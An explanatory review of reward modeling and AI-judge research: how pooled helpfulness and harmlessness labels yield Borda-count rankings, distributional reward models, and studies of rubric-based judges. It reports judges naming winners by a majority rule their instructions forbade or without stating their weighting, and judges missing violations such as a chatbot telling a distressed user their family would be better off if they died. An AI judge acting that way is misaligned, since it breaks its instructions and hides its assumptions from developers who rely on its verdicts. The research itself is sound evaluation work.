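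The aim is to make training more efficient by focusing on responses that both scorers favor or both reject. But ignoring conflicts between the scorers means that a very helpful but somewhat unsafe response goes unpenalized, whereas a safety-leaning rule would have penalized it.

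## What one score learns from labels made under two rubrics

The Peking University datasets keep separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels for each pair, but developers often pool labels made under different rubrics to train one reward model. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that, under idealized conditions, such a model ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century.

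### Hidden context and Borda count

Hidden context is anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or a moment of carelessness. When a developer pools Anthropic's two sets, the hidden context includes the worker's task, because the model is trained on which reply won but not on whether the worker was judging helpfulness or harm.

Formally, a response a has a value u(a, z) that depends on the hidden context z. The annotator picks the response with the higher value under their own z. Across all contexts, the labels reveal only p(a, b), the share that favor a over b. The Borda count of a response is its average win rate against the possible responses to the same prompt:

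BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over all responses b

Comparing a response with itself counts as a tie. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, whose election rule gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary Bradley-Terry training scores response a above response b exactly when BC(a) > BC(b). The proof assumes unlimited labels, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a model that can give each response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that also covers uneven sampling. With uneven sampling, the relevant win rate is against a response drawn the same way as those in the training pairs.

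The proof considers the best fit, where training can't reduce the penalty any further. At that point, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would reduce the penalty. The predicted rate for a response a is the average of a logistic function of r(a) − r(c) over all possible opponents c, where r is the score. This average rises with r(a), so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

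### A two-thirds threshold

Suppose a user asks a risky question and gets one of three responses. A answers in full, B gives the safe part of the answer with a warning, and C refuses without explanation. Labelers judging helpfulness rank them A, B, C. Labelers judging safety rank them B, C, A, with B above C because Meta's and the Peking University researchers' guidelines both favored a safe, informative answer over a bare refusal. Let p be the share of labels made for helpfulness.

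A beats each opponent only in the helpfulness labels, so its two win rates add up to 2p. B beats A in the safety labels and C in all of them, for a total of (1 − p) + 1, or 2 − p. The learned score therefore favors A over B only if

2p > 2 − p

that is, if p is above two-thirds.

At p = 0.55, A's total is 1.10 and B's is 1.45. Most labels prefer A to B, yet the reward model gives B the higher score. With A's score set to 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C.

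| Comparison | Share of labels | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 37% |
| A beats C | 55% | 73% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can reproduce all the label shares. The best fit matches each response's average win rate (A wins 55% of its comparisons in both columns), but predicts the wrong winner between A and B.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows the same pattern in a vote on colors. Three people rank the colors blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6, although blue is the majority's first choice.

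This outcome isn't necessarily bad. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda count favors broadly acceptable responses over ones with strong but narrow support. B is first or second in every label, while A is last in 45% of them, and many developers would choose B.

But the rule can also rank a response first when most people prefer another one that has a higher average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. The first gives 60% of people a benefit of 10 and the rest nothing, for an average of 6. The second gives 90% a benefit of 3 and the rest 1, for an average of 2.8. The third gives everyone 2. Most people prefer the first response to either of the others, but its average win rate against the other two is 60%, while the second's is 65%, so the second gets the highest score.

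### The data mix as a trade-off rule

Raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the winner from B to A, even though no annotator changes their judgments. The proportions of the data mix therefore set a trade-off, as the weight w does in the dog-training example, but nobody has to state it. These proportions may reflect only the annotation budget for each task.

Anthropic's data contains 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If both sets covered the same requests, the share of helpfulness labels would be p = 0.73 and A would win, whereas B would win if the sets were the same size. But the two sets contain very different requests, so the share varies by prompt, and a model trained on both may learn to score each kind of request differently. The relative sizes of the sets should matter most for prompts that resemble both, such as requests for medical advice.

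Unlike w, the data mix does not account for the size of the gaps. If only two responses are possible, the one preferred under the rubric that supplied more labels gets the higher score, even if the preference under the other rubric was far stronger. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Each label counts the same, so a slight inconvenience to most users outweighs a large benefit to the rest.

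More labels of the same kind can't show whether an answer or a refusal has the higher average value across the two rubrics. Suppose a refusal is worth 0 under both rubrics, and an answer is worth +3 under one and −1 under the other. With equal numbers of labels from each rubric, the answer wins half the comparisons and its average value is +1. If it were worth +1 and −3 instead, it would still win half, but its average value would be −1. No training method can distinguish these cases from the labels alone. Halpern and colleagues report that collecting two comparisons from each annotator, rather than one, can reveal the mix of annotator types under certain assumptions.

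Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average value. Ordinary carelessness might add noise of this kind, but a change of rubric does not, because it moves A from first place to last and B by only one place.

### How a third response changes the verdict

If C is not among the possible responses, A beats B in 55% of labels and gets the higher score. Adding C gives B the higher score, even though A and B are unchanged and C loses to B in every label. Borda count lacks the property voting theorists call "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

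Near-copies of the refusal C make the problem worse, and language models often produce many versions of the same refusal. With k versions of C, A outscores B only when p is above (k + 1)/(k + 2). That threshold is 50% with no refusals, two-thirds with one, 75% with two and 90% with eight. It rises because B beats every refusal in all the labels, while A beats them only in the helpfulness labels. Adding a near-copy of A to the original three responses lowers the threshold from two-thirds to 62.5%.

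Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model can learn such accidents of sampling as if they were human preferences. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, though someone still has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies.

Annotators can also use the third response to change which response wins. At p = 0.55, suppose everyone labeling for helpfulness falsely ranks C above B. B's total falls from 1.45 to 0.90, C's rises from 0.45 to 1.00, and A's stays at 1.10, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who understand the rule have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

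### Objections to the Borda interpretation

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual labeling procedure avoids Borda count. Most pairs get only one label, or developers reduce several labels to a majority vote. Every p(a, b) is then 0 or 1, and the learned score ranks responses by how many opponents they beat. This is the Copeland rule, under which a response that beats every other always comes first. With majority labels, the threshold for A to win would fall from two-thirds to one-half whether or not C was present, so A would win at p = 0.55.

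The argument is convincing for majority votes but weaker for single labels. If one annotator labeled each of the three pairs, with rubrics drawn at random, A would win both its comparisons only 30% of the time, and B would win both of its comparisons 45% of the time. The other 25% of the time, each response would win once, forming a cycle. A reward model also uses the same parameters for many similar prompts, so it can't fit every label separately. In effect it averages them, which makes the proportions matter again. Anthropic's pooled data has single labels, so Borda count is probably still the better guide to what a model learns from it.

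*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) raises a broader objection. Elections have a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks them all. In preference training, each annotator sees a tiny sample of the unlimited possible responses, and the model has to score responses that no one has compared. The model's limits can therefore matter as much as the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator, which Borda count never does. The theorem is therefore a guide to what the training objective favors, but a real model may depart from it.

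### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to detect hidden context that nobody recorded. The reward model predicts a range of scores that a response might get in different contexts, instead of a single score. One version predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a bell curve. Another predicts a probability for each of ten evenly spaced values on the scale.

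In the bell-curve version, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More data doesn't necessarily shrink the spread, because it represents disagreement between contexts rather than a shortage of labels.

A developer can use the spread to score responses cautiously, by their 1st percentile instead of their mean. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer ranks higher by mean, but the refusal ranks higher by 1st percentile, at about −0.2 compared with −2.7.

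### The test on Anthropic's data

Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained models on Anthropic's combined labels, but the prompt indicated which rubric to apply. To remove this cue, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite rubric. Each kind of prompt then had labels from both rubrics, unlike in Anthropic's original data. But for each kind of prompt, people made the labels under one rubric and GPT-3.5 made those under the other, so some of the conflict between the labels may come from differences between the labelers.

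The researchers then tested reward models based on Llama 2 7B on 187 response pairs. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response to a prompt written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. They also measured how often the models matched the human labels in Anthropic's helpfulness test set.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
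| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With cautious scoring, the ten-value model preferred the harmful response in 25 of the 187 pairs, down from 60, with no loss of helpfulness accuracy. The bell-curve model improved less, from 57 to 38. Without cautious scoring, both distributional models did worse than the ordinary combined model, which preferred the harmful response in 47 pairs. With it, the ten-value model did clearly better than the ordinary combined model, but the bell-curve model's advantage of nine pairs could be chance.

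None of the models trained on combined labels came close to the harmlessness model's 3.7%. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that developers who know the rubric behind each label could train separate models and combine them explicitly. Their method is meant for cases where nobody recorded the rubric, or where annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

The cautious score might also penalize useful answers that only look risky. The helpfulness test would probably miss this, because most of its prompts are ordinary requests. XSTest would be a better check, because its prompts sound alarming but are safe. The experiment covered only the reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with the cautious scores would behave.

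To measure conflict across a whole dataset, the researchers calculated r², the share of variation in scores that the responses explain. The rest is due to hidden context. For the bell-curve model, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the combined data. For the ten-value model, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

Both versions detected the added conflict, but a single r² is hard to interpret because 0.53 came from mixed rubrics in one version and a single rubric in the other. To know whether their own r² was low, developers would need a comparable dataset labeled under only one rubric, which they may not have if they never recorded which rubric each label used.

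### Later methods

The bell-curve version did poorly on ordinary disagreements among annotators. Zhang and colleagues tested it on their two datasets with several annotations per pair. It matched annotators' choices 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 65% to 68% for standard Bradley-Terry models. Given one pair on which annotators strongly disagreed and one on which they didn't, it identified the disputed pair 55% and 57% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

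A modified version, which also learned from ties and the strength of each preference, was as accurate as ordinary models and identified disputed pairs 62% and 58% of the time. These disagreements were mostly about style or unclear prompts, so they may be harder to detect than those created by deliberately mixing opposing rubrics half and half.

A bell curve also describes scores from two rubrics poorly, because it has one peak in the middle, where neither rubric may put the response. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) introduces a model that can predict several peaks. The model did so more often for examples on which people disagreed more strongly. On one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, its predicted distributions were closer to the annotators' scores than a single-score model's were.

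In another follow-up, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the spread. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted probabilities, r² and the cautious ranking unchanged. The missing scale therefore doesn't undermine the results on Anthropic's data, but a standard deviation of 2 means nothing by itself. To fix the scale, they add two coarse labels for each response, which record whether it meets a low and a high standard of quality. With those labels, their models outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with divided preferences.

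Even an accurate spread doesn't show which rubric led to a low score. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a method that learns a set of reward functions, each meant to represent one group's preferences across all responses. The method starts with many random candidates and goes through the labels in random order. At each label, it keeps only the candidates that rank the pair as labeled, or skips the label if none of the remaining candidates do. Different orders leave different candidates, and repeated rounds of selection and small random changes improve them.

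Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues consider the missing identity a problem mainly for tasks with several steps, since the risk of a single chatbot answer depends only on the spread of its own scores. That is true if the developer wants to avoid any low score, whatever its cause. A developer who would accept an unhelpful answer but not a dangerous one also needs to know which rubric produced the low score.

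## AI judges whose rubric does not say how to weigh its criteria

A reward model has to learn a trade-off from its labels, but a developer could state one in an AI judge's prompt. Many prompts give no weights, so when the criteria conflict, the judge can name a winner only by assuming which ones matter more. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this "silent value completion" if the judge doesn't state the assumption. They devised a test for whether a rubric justifies a winner, then checked whether AI judges name one even when the rubric doesn't justify one.

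### When a rubric supports a verdict

A verdict has support if every set of weights that the rubric permits favors the same response. For each criterion, let x be A's score minus B's and let w be the weight. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. The weighted difference between the responses is

D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Different weights give different values of D, but only the two extremes matter:

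lowest = min D and highest = max D, over all permitted weights

The rubric supports A as the winner if the lowest value is above zero, and B if the highest value is below zero. Otherwise, the rubric does not determine a winner.

In the dog-training example, A leads by 2 on helpfulness and trails by 3 on safety. If safety has weight s, then D = 2(1 − s) − 3s = 2 − 5s. If the rubric allows any s from 0.3 to 0.5, D can range from +0.5 to −0.5, so two judges could both follow the rubric and pick different responses.

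| Permitted weight on safety | Weighted difference | Supported winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | +1.5 to +0.5 | A |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | +0.5 to −0.5 | None |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.5 to −1.5 | B |
| 0 to 1 | +2 to −3 | None |

A developer can therefore choose a range of weights instead of an exact one. Any range entirely on one side of the 0.4 threshold decides which response in this pair is preferred, although other pairs have other thresholds. Narrowing the range can decide more pairs but never reverses a verdict that the wider range already supported.

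If a rubric gives no weights and implies only that each criterion counts for something, it supports preferring one response over another only when that response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Economists call this Pareto dominance. In a conflict pair, each response is better than the other on some criterion, so the rubric doesn't support preferring either.

### Six judges and a rule against guessing

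Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges recognize these open cases. It has 700 simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, and 4,200 pairs of answers. Each answer passes or fails on correctness, completeness, format, length and use of a required word, and a program verified every score. In one pair, both answers correctly give 66 as larger than 11. One includes all the required supporting facts but exceeds the nine-word limit, while the other stays within the limit but omits at least one fact.

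None of these criteria concerns safety. The results are relevant to helpfulness and safety only because those two criteria can also favor different responses under a rubric that doesn't say which should count for more.

In the main test, the judges saw only five unnamed entries, each marked as favoring A, B or neither, and not the answers themselves. They had to answer "underdetermined" whenever entries conflicted, and could not use weights, priorities or majority votes. Six open-weight models took the test without writing out any reasoning first. All six were right on all 2,855 pairs without a conflict, so they could read the entries and apply the rest of the rule. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they often named a winner instead of answering "underdetermined".

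| Judge | Conflicts given a winner | Same winner after swapping A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (8.8%) | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10.4%) | 102 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (17.6%) | 62 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22.4%) | 165 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (25.7%) | 72 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81.1%) | 176 |

The last column adds up to 577 cases, and in all of them the judge picked the response favored by more criteria, a majority rule the instructions had forbidden. Those cases are about a quarter of the 2,233 unsupported choices in the original order. The rest depended at least partly on which response came first. For example, GLM-4-9B picked whichever response was labeled A in both orders on 766 pairs.

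Because the entries were unnamed, judges also had no basis for weighting one criterion above another, so counting was an obvious shortcut. If one criterion were labeled as safety, a judge might prioritize it instead of counting.

Few real judge prompts include an instruction to leave conflicts unresolved. Given an ordinary prompt asking which response was better overall, the same six models picked a winner in 97% to 100% of the 849 conflicts that Pan and colleagues checked, even though they could have called a tie.

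When each criterion is pass or fail, counting how many a response passes is the same as giving them equal weights. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), existing rubric-based judges typically use equal weights. Equal weights at least make the assumption visible, but the trade-off between helpfulness and safety then depends on how the developer divides up the rubric. With one criterion for each, both have a weight of 0.5, and B wins the dog-training pair by half a point. If the developer splits helpfulness into three criteria and A leads by 2 points on each, safety's weight falls to 0.25 and A wins by 0.75 points.

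### What reasoning does not fix

Models that write out intermediate steps before answering follow the rule much better. Pan and colleagues tested three such models on all 243 combinations of five entries, 180 of which contain a conflict. Each model judged every combination three times in each of two orders and three formats. The models broke the rule in only two of the 9,720 judgments on conflicts. They broke it in 2,075 (21%) with reasoning turned off and the same sampling settings. The reasoning models also passed all 3,402 checks on pairs without a conflict, so they weren't just refusing to pick winners.

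Even a judge that follows the rule perfectly leaves the pair without a winner, and reasoning can't recover a weight that the developer never specified. If the prompt doesn't say how to handle conflicts between criteria, a strong model may choose its own weighting.

GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, read the full text of 200 conflict pairs in both orders, for 400 presentations. When the prompt included the explicit rule for conflicts, the model never named a winner. When the prompt asked for a comparison on each criterion and an overall assessment but gave no rule for conflicts, it named a winner in 176 presentations (44%), even though its own comparisons showed a conflict every time. In 119 of the 400 presentations (29.8%), it named a winner without stating the assumption behind the choice.

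The prompt allowed an explanation but didn't require one, and 52 of those 119 answers contained none. The most common explanation was that one response met more criteria. Requiring an explanation would probably reduce the 29.8%, although a stated assumption can still be poor.

GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 96% of presentations where four criteria favored one response and one favored the other, but in only 5% where the criteria split one to one. On less artificial responses, it rarely declined to name a winner, even when the rubric had just one criterion for helpfulness and one for safety, which resembles the one-to-one case.

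Those responses came from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall verdict. Pan and colleagues used the 73 pairs for which all four raters agreed on which response, if either, was better on each criterion. With no rule for resolving conflicts between criteria, GPT-6.1-sol found a conflict in 37 presentations and named a winner in 36 of them. It stated its assumption in 29 of those 36, left it out in six and was ambiguous in one. It stated its assumption much more often than it did on TradeoffBench.

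Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol never named a winner when its own criterion scores conflicted, but its scores didn't always conflict where the human raters' scores did. On the 23 pairs where the raters' scores conflicted, it named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. Three smaller reasoning models did so in 54% to 86% of theirs. In every one of these cases, the judge applied the rule correctly to its own criterion scores, which differed from the raters'.

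### Same scores, different winners

Judges can therefore disagree because they score the criteria differently or because they weigh them differently. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tried to separate these causes. They had 21 AI judges compare the two responses in each of about 50,000 pairs on 87 attributes, such as clarity and harmfulness, and pick an overall winner. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on an average of 85.9% of attribute comparisons. This average excludes two judges with severe position bias and all comparisons where either judge was undecided or changed its answer when the responses were reordered. These exclusions probably make agreement look higher.

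When judges picked different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time but on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

Two judges sometimes picked different winners even when they agreed on every attribute for which both gave a definite answer. This happened in 14.5% of cases with at least 20 such attributes, and it is the best evidence that judges weigh attributes differently. Cao and colleagues also estimated the weights that best predicted each judge's verdicts. A judge's weights were very similar when estimated from separate halves of the data, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. These weights describe the verdicts and may not match how a judge reaches them. Still, they suggest that each judge has its own fairly stable, unwritten rule for trading off attributes.

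People also weigh the same scores differently. On seven of MultiPref's 23 conflict pairs, raters picked opposite overall winners, and on four of those seven, raters who disagreed had given identical scores on all three criteria.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses from Anthropic's harmlessness set and PKU-SafeRLHF on 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favored different responses. On those pairs, Anthropic's labels usually matched principles such as "reject cruelty" rather than "be helpful", as we would expect from a task about harm, but they did not match any one principle every time.

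Buyl and colleagues also provide some evidence about how PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators settled conflicts in their overall verdicts. The researchers ranked the principles by how often each won, separately for the overall, helpfulness and safety labels. The overall ranking ordered 25.6% of principle pairs differently from the helpfulness ranking and 32.1% differently from the safety ranking. The overall labels may lean toward helpfulness, but each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. The result also depends on GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles.

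### Whose scores go in

A verdict can have full support and still differ from the one a particular person would give. Pan and colleagues measured this without an AI judge by applying the Pareto rule to MultiPref's human scores. They first predicted each rater's overall verdict from that rater's own criterion scores, then from the average of the other three raters' scores.

In 2,707 cases, both sets of scores produced a winner and the rater's overall verdict wasn't a tie. The rule gave a different winner from the rater's verdict in 16 of these cases (0.6%) when applied to the rater's own scores, and in 780 (28.8%) when applied to the average of the other raters' scores. Averaging doesn't explain the gap, because using scores from just one other rater raised disagreement by a similar amount, from 0.6% to 29.9%, on a slightly smaller set of cases.

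The low figure isn't surprising, since someone who prefers A on some criteria and B on none will almost always prefer A overall. Some raters may also have chosen a winner first and then filled in scores to match. The high figure is close to the ordinary rate of disagreement between people, which is about 30% of pairs. In the audit, neither set of scores contained a conflict between criteria, so different weights can't explain the extra disagreement. It must come from how people scored the responses.

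Neither better weights nor a judge that reasoned perfectly would fix this. A rater's own verdict is also not necessarily the right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings, and finds that this affects which AI judge appears to perform best.

### Settling more pairs with partial weights

A developer who wants fewer open cases can specify a range of weights. Pan and colleagues measured the effect on data from HUMAINE, a project by the research company Prolific. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how participants in the US and UK chatted with two anonymous models at once about a topic of their choice. They then compared the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, and "Trust, Ethics & Safety", and picked an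 overall winner. They could call a tie on any of these.

The Pareto rule produced a winner in 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Pan and colleagues then let each criterion's weight range from 0.2 to 0.4. If three criteria favor A and one favors B, the three weigh at least 0.6 together and the one weighs at most 0.4, so A leads by at least 0.2 and wins. If two favor A, one favors B and the fourth is tied, A's lead can fall to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, so the pair stays undecided.

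The range settled another 756 comparisons, or 2.5 percentage points. Equal weights would also settle the two-against-one cases. The table shows how often each kind of verdict contradicted the participant's overall choice, excluding overall ties.

| How the criteria split | Comparisons | Contradicted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None against the winner | 22,437 | 196 | 0.9% |
| Three against one | 723 | 28 | 3.9% |
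| Two against one, one tied | 2,002 | 263 | 13.1% |

The extra verdicts are therefore less reliable, but there are so few in the three-against-one group that the overall error rate rises only from 0.87% to 0.97%. That average would be of little use to a developer who mainly cares about the conflicts.

Pan and colleagues also tried a range of weights that protects safety, capping it at 0.55 and each of the other criteria at 0.4. If safety alone opposes the other three criteria, the lowest difference is 0.45 − 0.55, or −0.1, so the range doesn't settle which response is preferred. By the published counts, participants sided with safety in only 14 of the 225 such cases that had a clear overall winner (6.2%). When one of the other criteria stood alone, participants sided with it in 14 of 498 cases (2.8%).

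So safety may have carried somewhat more weight than the other criteria, but the other three together nearly always outweighed it. We can't infer much about dangerous requests from this, because most of the conversations were about finding information. Participants called a tie on "Trust, Ethics & Safety" in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in 10%. Petrova and colleagues conclude that ordinary chats rarely give people enough to judge safety by, and they recommend scenarios designed to test it.

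A person's past choices on conflict pairs can also narrow the range of possible weights. Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier conflict pairs from each of 80 MultiPref raters, which settled 110 more cases. But among the 106 cases without an overall tie, 16 verdicts (15.1%) contradicted the rater. Two raters had made choices that no set of weights could explain.

### The cost of leaving pairs open

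Pan and colleagues recommend dividing the judge's job into steps. A person or model scores each criterion, and a short program works out whether the permitted weights support a winner. If they don't, the pair remains undecided unless the developer states an extra assumption. A separate check then compares the verdicts with those of the people they are meant to represent.

Having a model score each criterion and a program compute the verdict makes the trade-off visible and takes almost no computation. But when Pan and colleagues tried this with two reasoning models, the scores agreed with human ratings no better than when the models did both jobs.

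Open pairs are also a problem for training, because each training pair needs a preferred response. A developer could drop them, but if the rubric gives no weights, that would remove every pair in which helpfulness and safety conflict. The reward model would then have no examples of the trade-off and would have to extrapolate from easier pairs. Having people judge the open pairs avoids this but takes reviewing time. In HUMAINE, people reviewing only the two-against-one cases would check 8.3% of the verdicts reached with equal weights and catch 54% of those that contradicted the participant's choice.

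Some safety policies can't be expressed as a range of weights. Meta's rule for Llama 2 ignored helpfulness when a response's safety score was below 0.15. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) includes "non-compensation rules" among its repairs for faulty rubrics, so that strength in one area can't make up for failure in another. Weighted sums always allow such compensation unless a weight is zero. A developer who considers some harms unacceptable, however helpful the response, would need to write a separate rule for them.

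## What happens when a scorer's written rules change

A developer who writes a separate rule against a harm relies on the AI judge to apply it consistently, whatever other rules are in the prompt. In November 2026, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues reported in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges often don't. They kept the response and the rule fixed, changed how many other rules the judge had to check at the same time, and got different verdicts.

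### One rule alone and among 57

In the main example, a user asks whether it is safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep and demands a straight answer. The chatbot replies that melatonin is generally considered safe for short-term use and that it would probably try it for a few weeks. It doesn't encourage the user to contact a doctor. The judge is Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, and the rules come from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how OpenAI's models should behave.

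| Rule | Checked alone | Checked with all 57 rules |
|---|---|---|
| No topic is off limits | No violation | No violation |
| Be concise and conversational | No violation | No violation |
| Provide information without giving regulated advice | Violation | No violation |

A response violates a set of rules if it violates at least one of them. If v is 1 for a rule that the response violates and 0 for any other,

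violation of the set = max(v₁, v₂, …, v₅₇)

Haiku returned 1 for the regulated-advice rule, so the maximum is 1 regardless of the other 56 values. But it returned 0 for the full set.

The cause seems to be that, with 57 rules, the judge formed an overall impression of the reply instead of checking whether it broke any of them. With one rule, the judge wrote in its reasoning that the reply crossed into regulated medical advice, but with 57 it wrote that "on balance" it saw no major violations, only perhaps a minor concern about a missing safety disclaimer.

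Liao and colleagues found that when judges are inconsistent, they are almost always more lenient on a rule that is part of a larger set. In every model they tested, inconsistency increased with the number of rules.

Some of that increase could come from false alarms adding up. Suppose a judge checks a harmless response against each rule separately, with an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging it each time. Over 57 checks, it would flag at least one violation 68% of the time. A correct verdict of no violation on the full set would then look inconsistent and lenient, and this would happen more often as the set grew. The published examples don't look like false alarms, though. In one, a chatbot tells a distressed user that their family would be better off if they died. Olmo-3-32B found a violation when it checked only the rule against encouraging self-harm, but none when it checked all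 57 rules.

Training the judge further helped, and so did rewriting the rules more clearly. Asking the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help. Checking each rule separately would avoid the problem, but it takes 57 requests per response and lets false alarms accumulate.

This leniency can also decide which of two responses wins. Suppose a second reply gives the same facts about melatonin but tells the parent to ask a pediatrician first. A judge that checks only the regulated-advice rule should prefer the second reply. If the judge checks all 57 rules together, it may find no violation in either reply, and the first could then win on helpfulness because it is more direct, even though the safety rule is still in the prompt.

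### Reversing a criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of the rules, whereas Liao and colleagues left the wording unchanged. They took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with criteria written by clinicians, and had a language model rewrite a criterion for each conversation to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then assessed the same response under both versions of the criterion.

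A response that passes the original criterion should usually fail the reversed one. But the judge mostly gave the same verdict under both, changing it in only 16.8% of cases for responses written by Google's Gemma and 32.2% for those written by Meta's Llama. A judge flipping a fair coin would have changed its verdict half the time, so random noise can't explain such low rates.

Even a perfect judge might not reach 100%, because a response that mentions no dose, for example, fails both "recommends a low dose" and "recommends a high dose". The researchers checked the rewritten criteria by hand, which should have removed some such cases but perhaps not all.

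The judge was poor at noticing changes in the response as well as changes in the rubric. In another test, a model wrote one response to satisfy a fixed criterion and another to violate it. The judge gave the expected verdict on both responses in 37.7% of 493 cases.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion, without the response. It scored above chance (0.5), and in some cases above 0.8. They take this as a sign that rubrics contain cues that influence verdicts, but the classifier could also do well because some criteria are harder to meet. Most responses will fail a criterion that requires an exact starting dose and pass one that requires a polite tone, so anyone could make a decent guess without reading the response. The reversal test is better evidence because it compares verdicts on the same response.

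Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and current judges probably follow a reversed criterion more often than it does. The reasoning models that Pan and colleagues tested almost never broke an explicit rule, but that rule was much simpler than a clinician's criterion.

Even when a judge reads the written criteria correctly, those criteria may explain only part of its overall verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark whose rubric has five criteria. It reports that the judges' scores on those criteria left, on average, about 55% of the variance in their overall verdicts unexplained, even when the scores were combined with formulas more flexible than a weighted sum. The unexplained part could include random noise as well as unwritten standards.

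### Changing the rubric or the judge

A developer who gets an unwelcome verdict can rewrite the rubric or replace the judge. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, compared these two changes using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six AI judges (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort) graded the same answers against the same detailed rubrics.

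Each judge's scores differed from the average of the other five by only 0.023 to 0.042, on a scale where full marks is 1. The choice of judge explained 0.2% of the variance in scores, while the answer being graded explained 95.6%. More expensive models gave almost the same scores.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Reliability here is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between answers, so a reliability of 1 would mean the judges were interchangeable.

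| What the judges had besides the question and answer | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Nothing | 0.628 |

Removing the rubric also raised average scores by 0.074. In the main experiment, every judge's average was within 0.012 of the panel's, so removing the rubric moved scores at least six times as much as any judge's leniency did. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different numbers of questions.

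The detailed criteria made no measurable difference once judges had the official answer. The result has limited implications for helpfulness and safety, because there is no official answer for how much risk to accept in exchange for a useful response. Judges who share a rubric can agree closely on an exam but not on a conflict pair.

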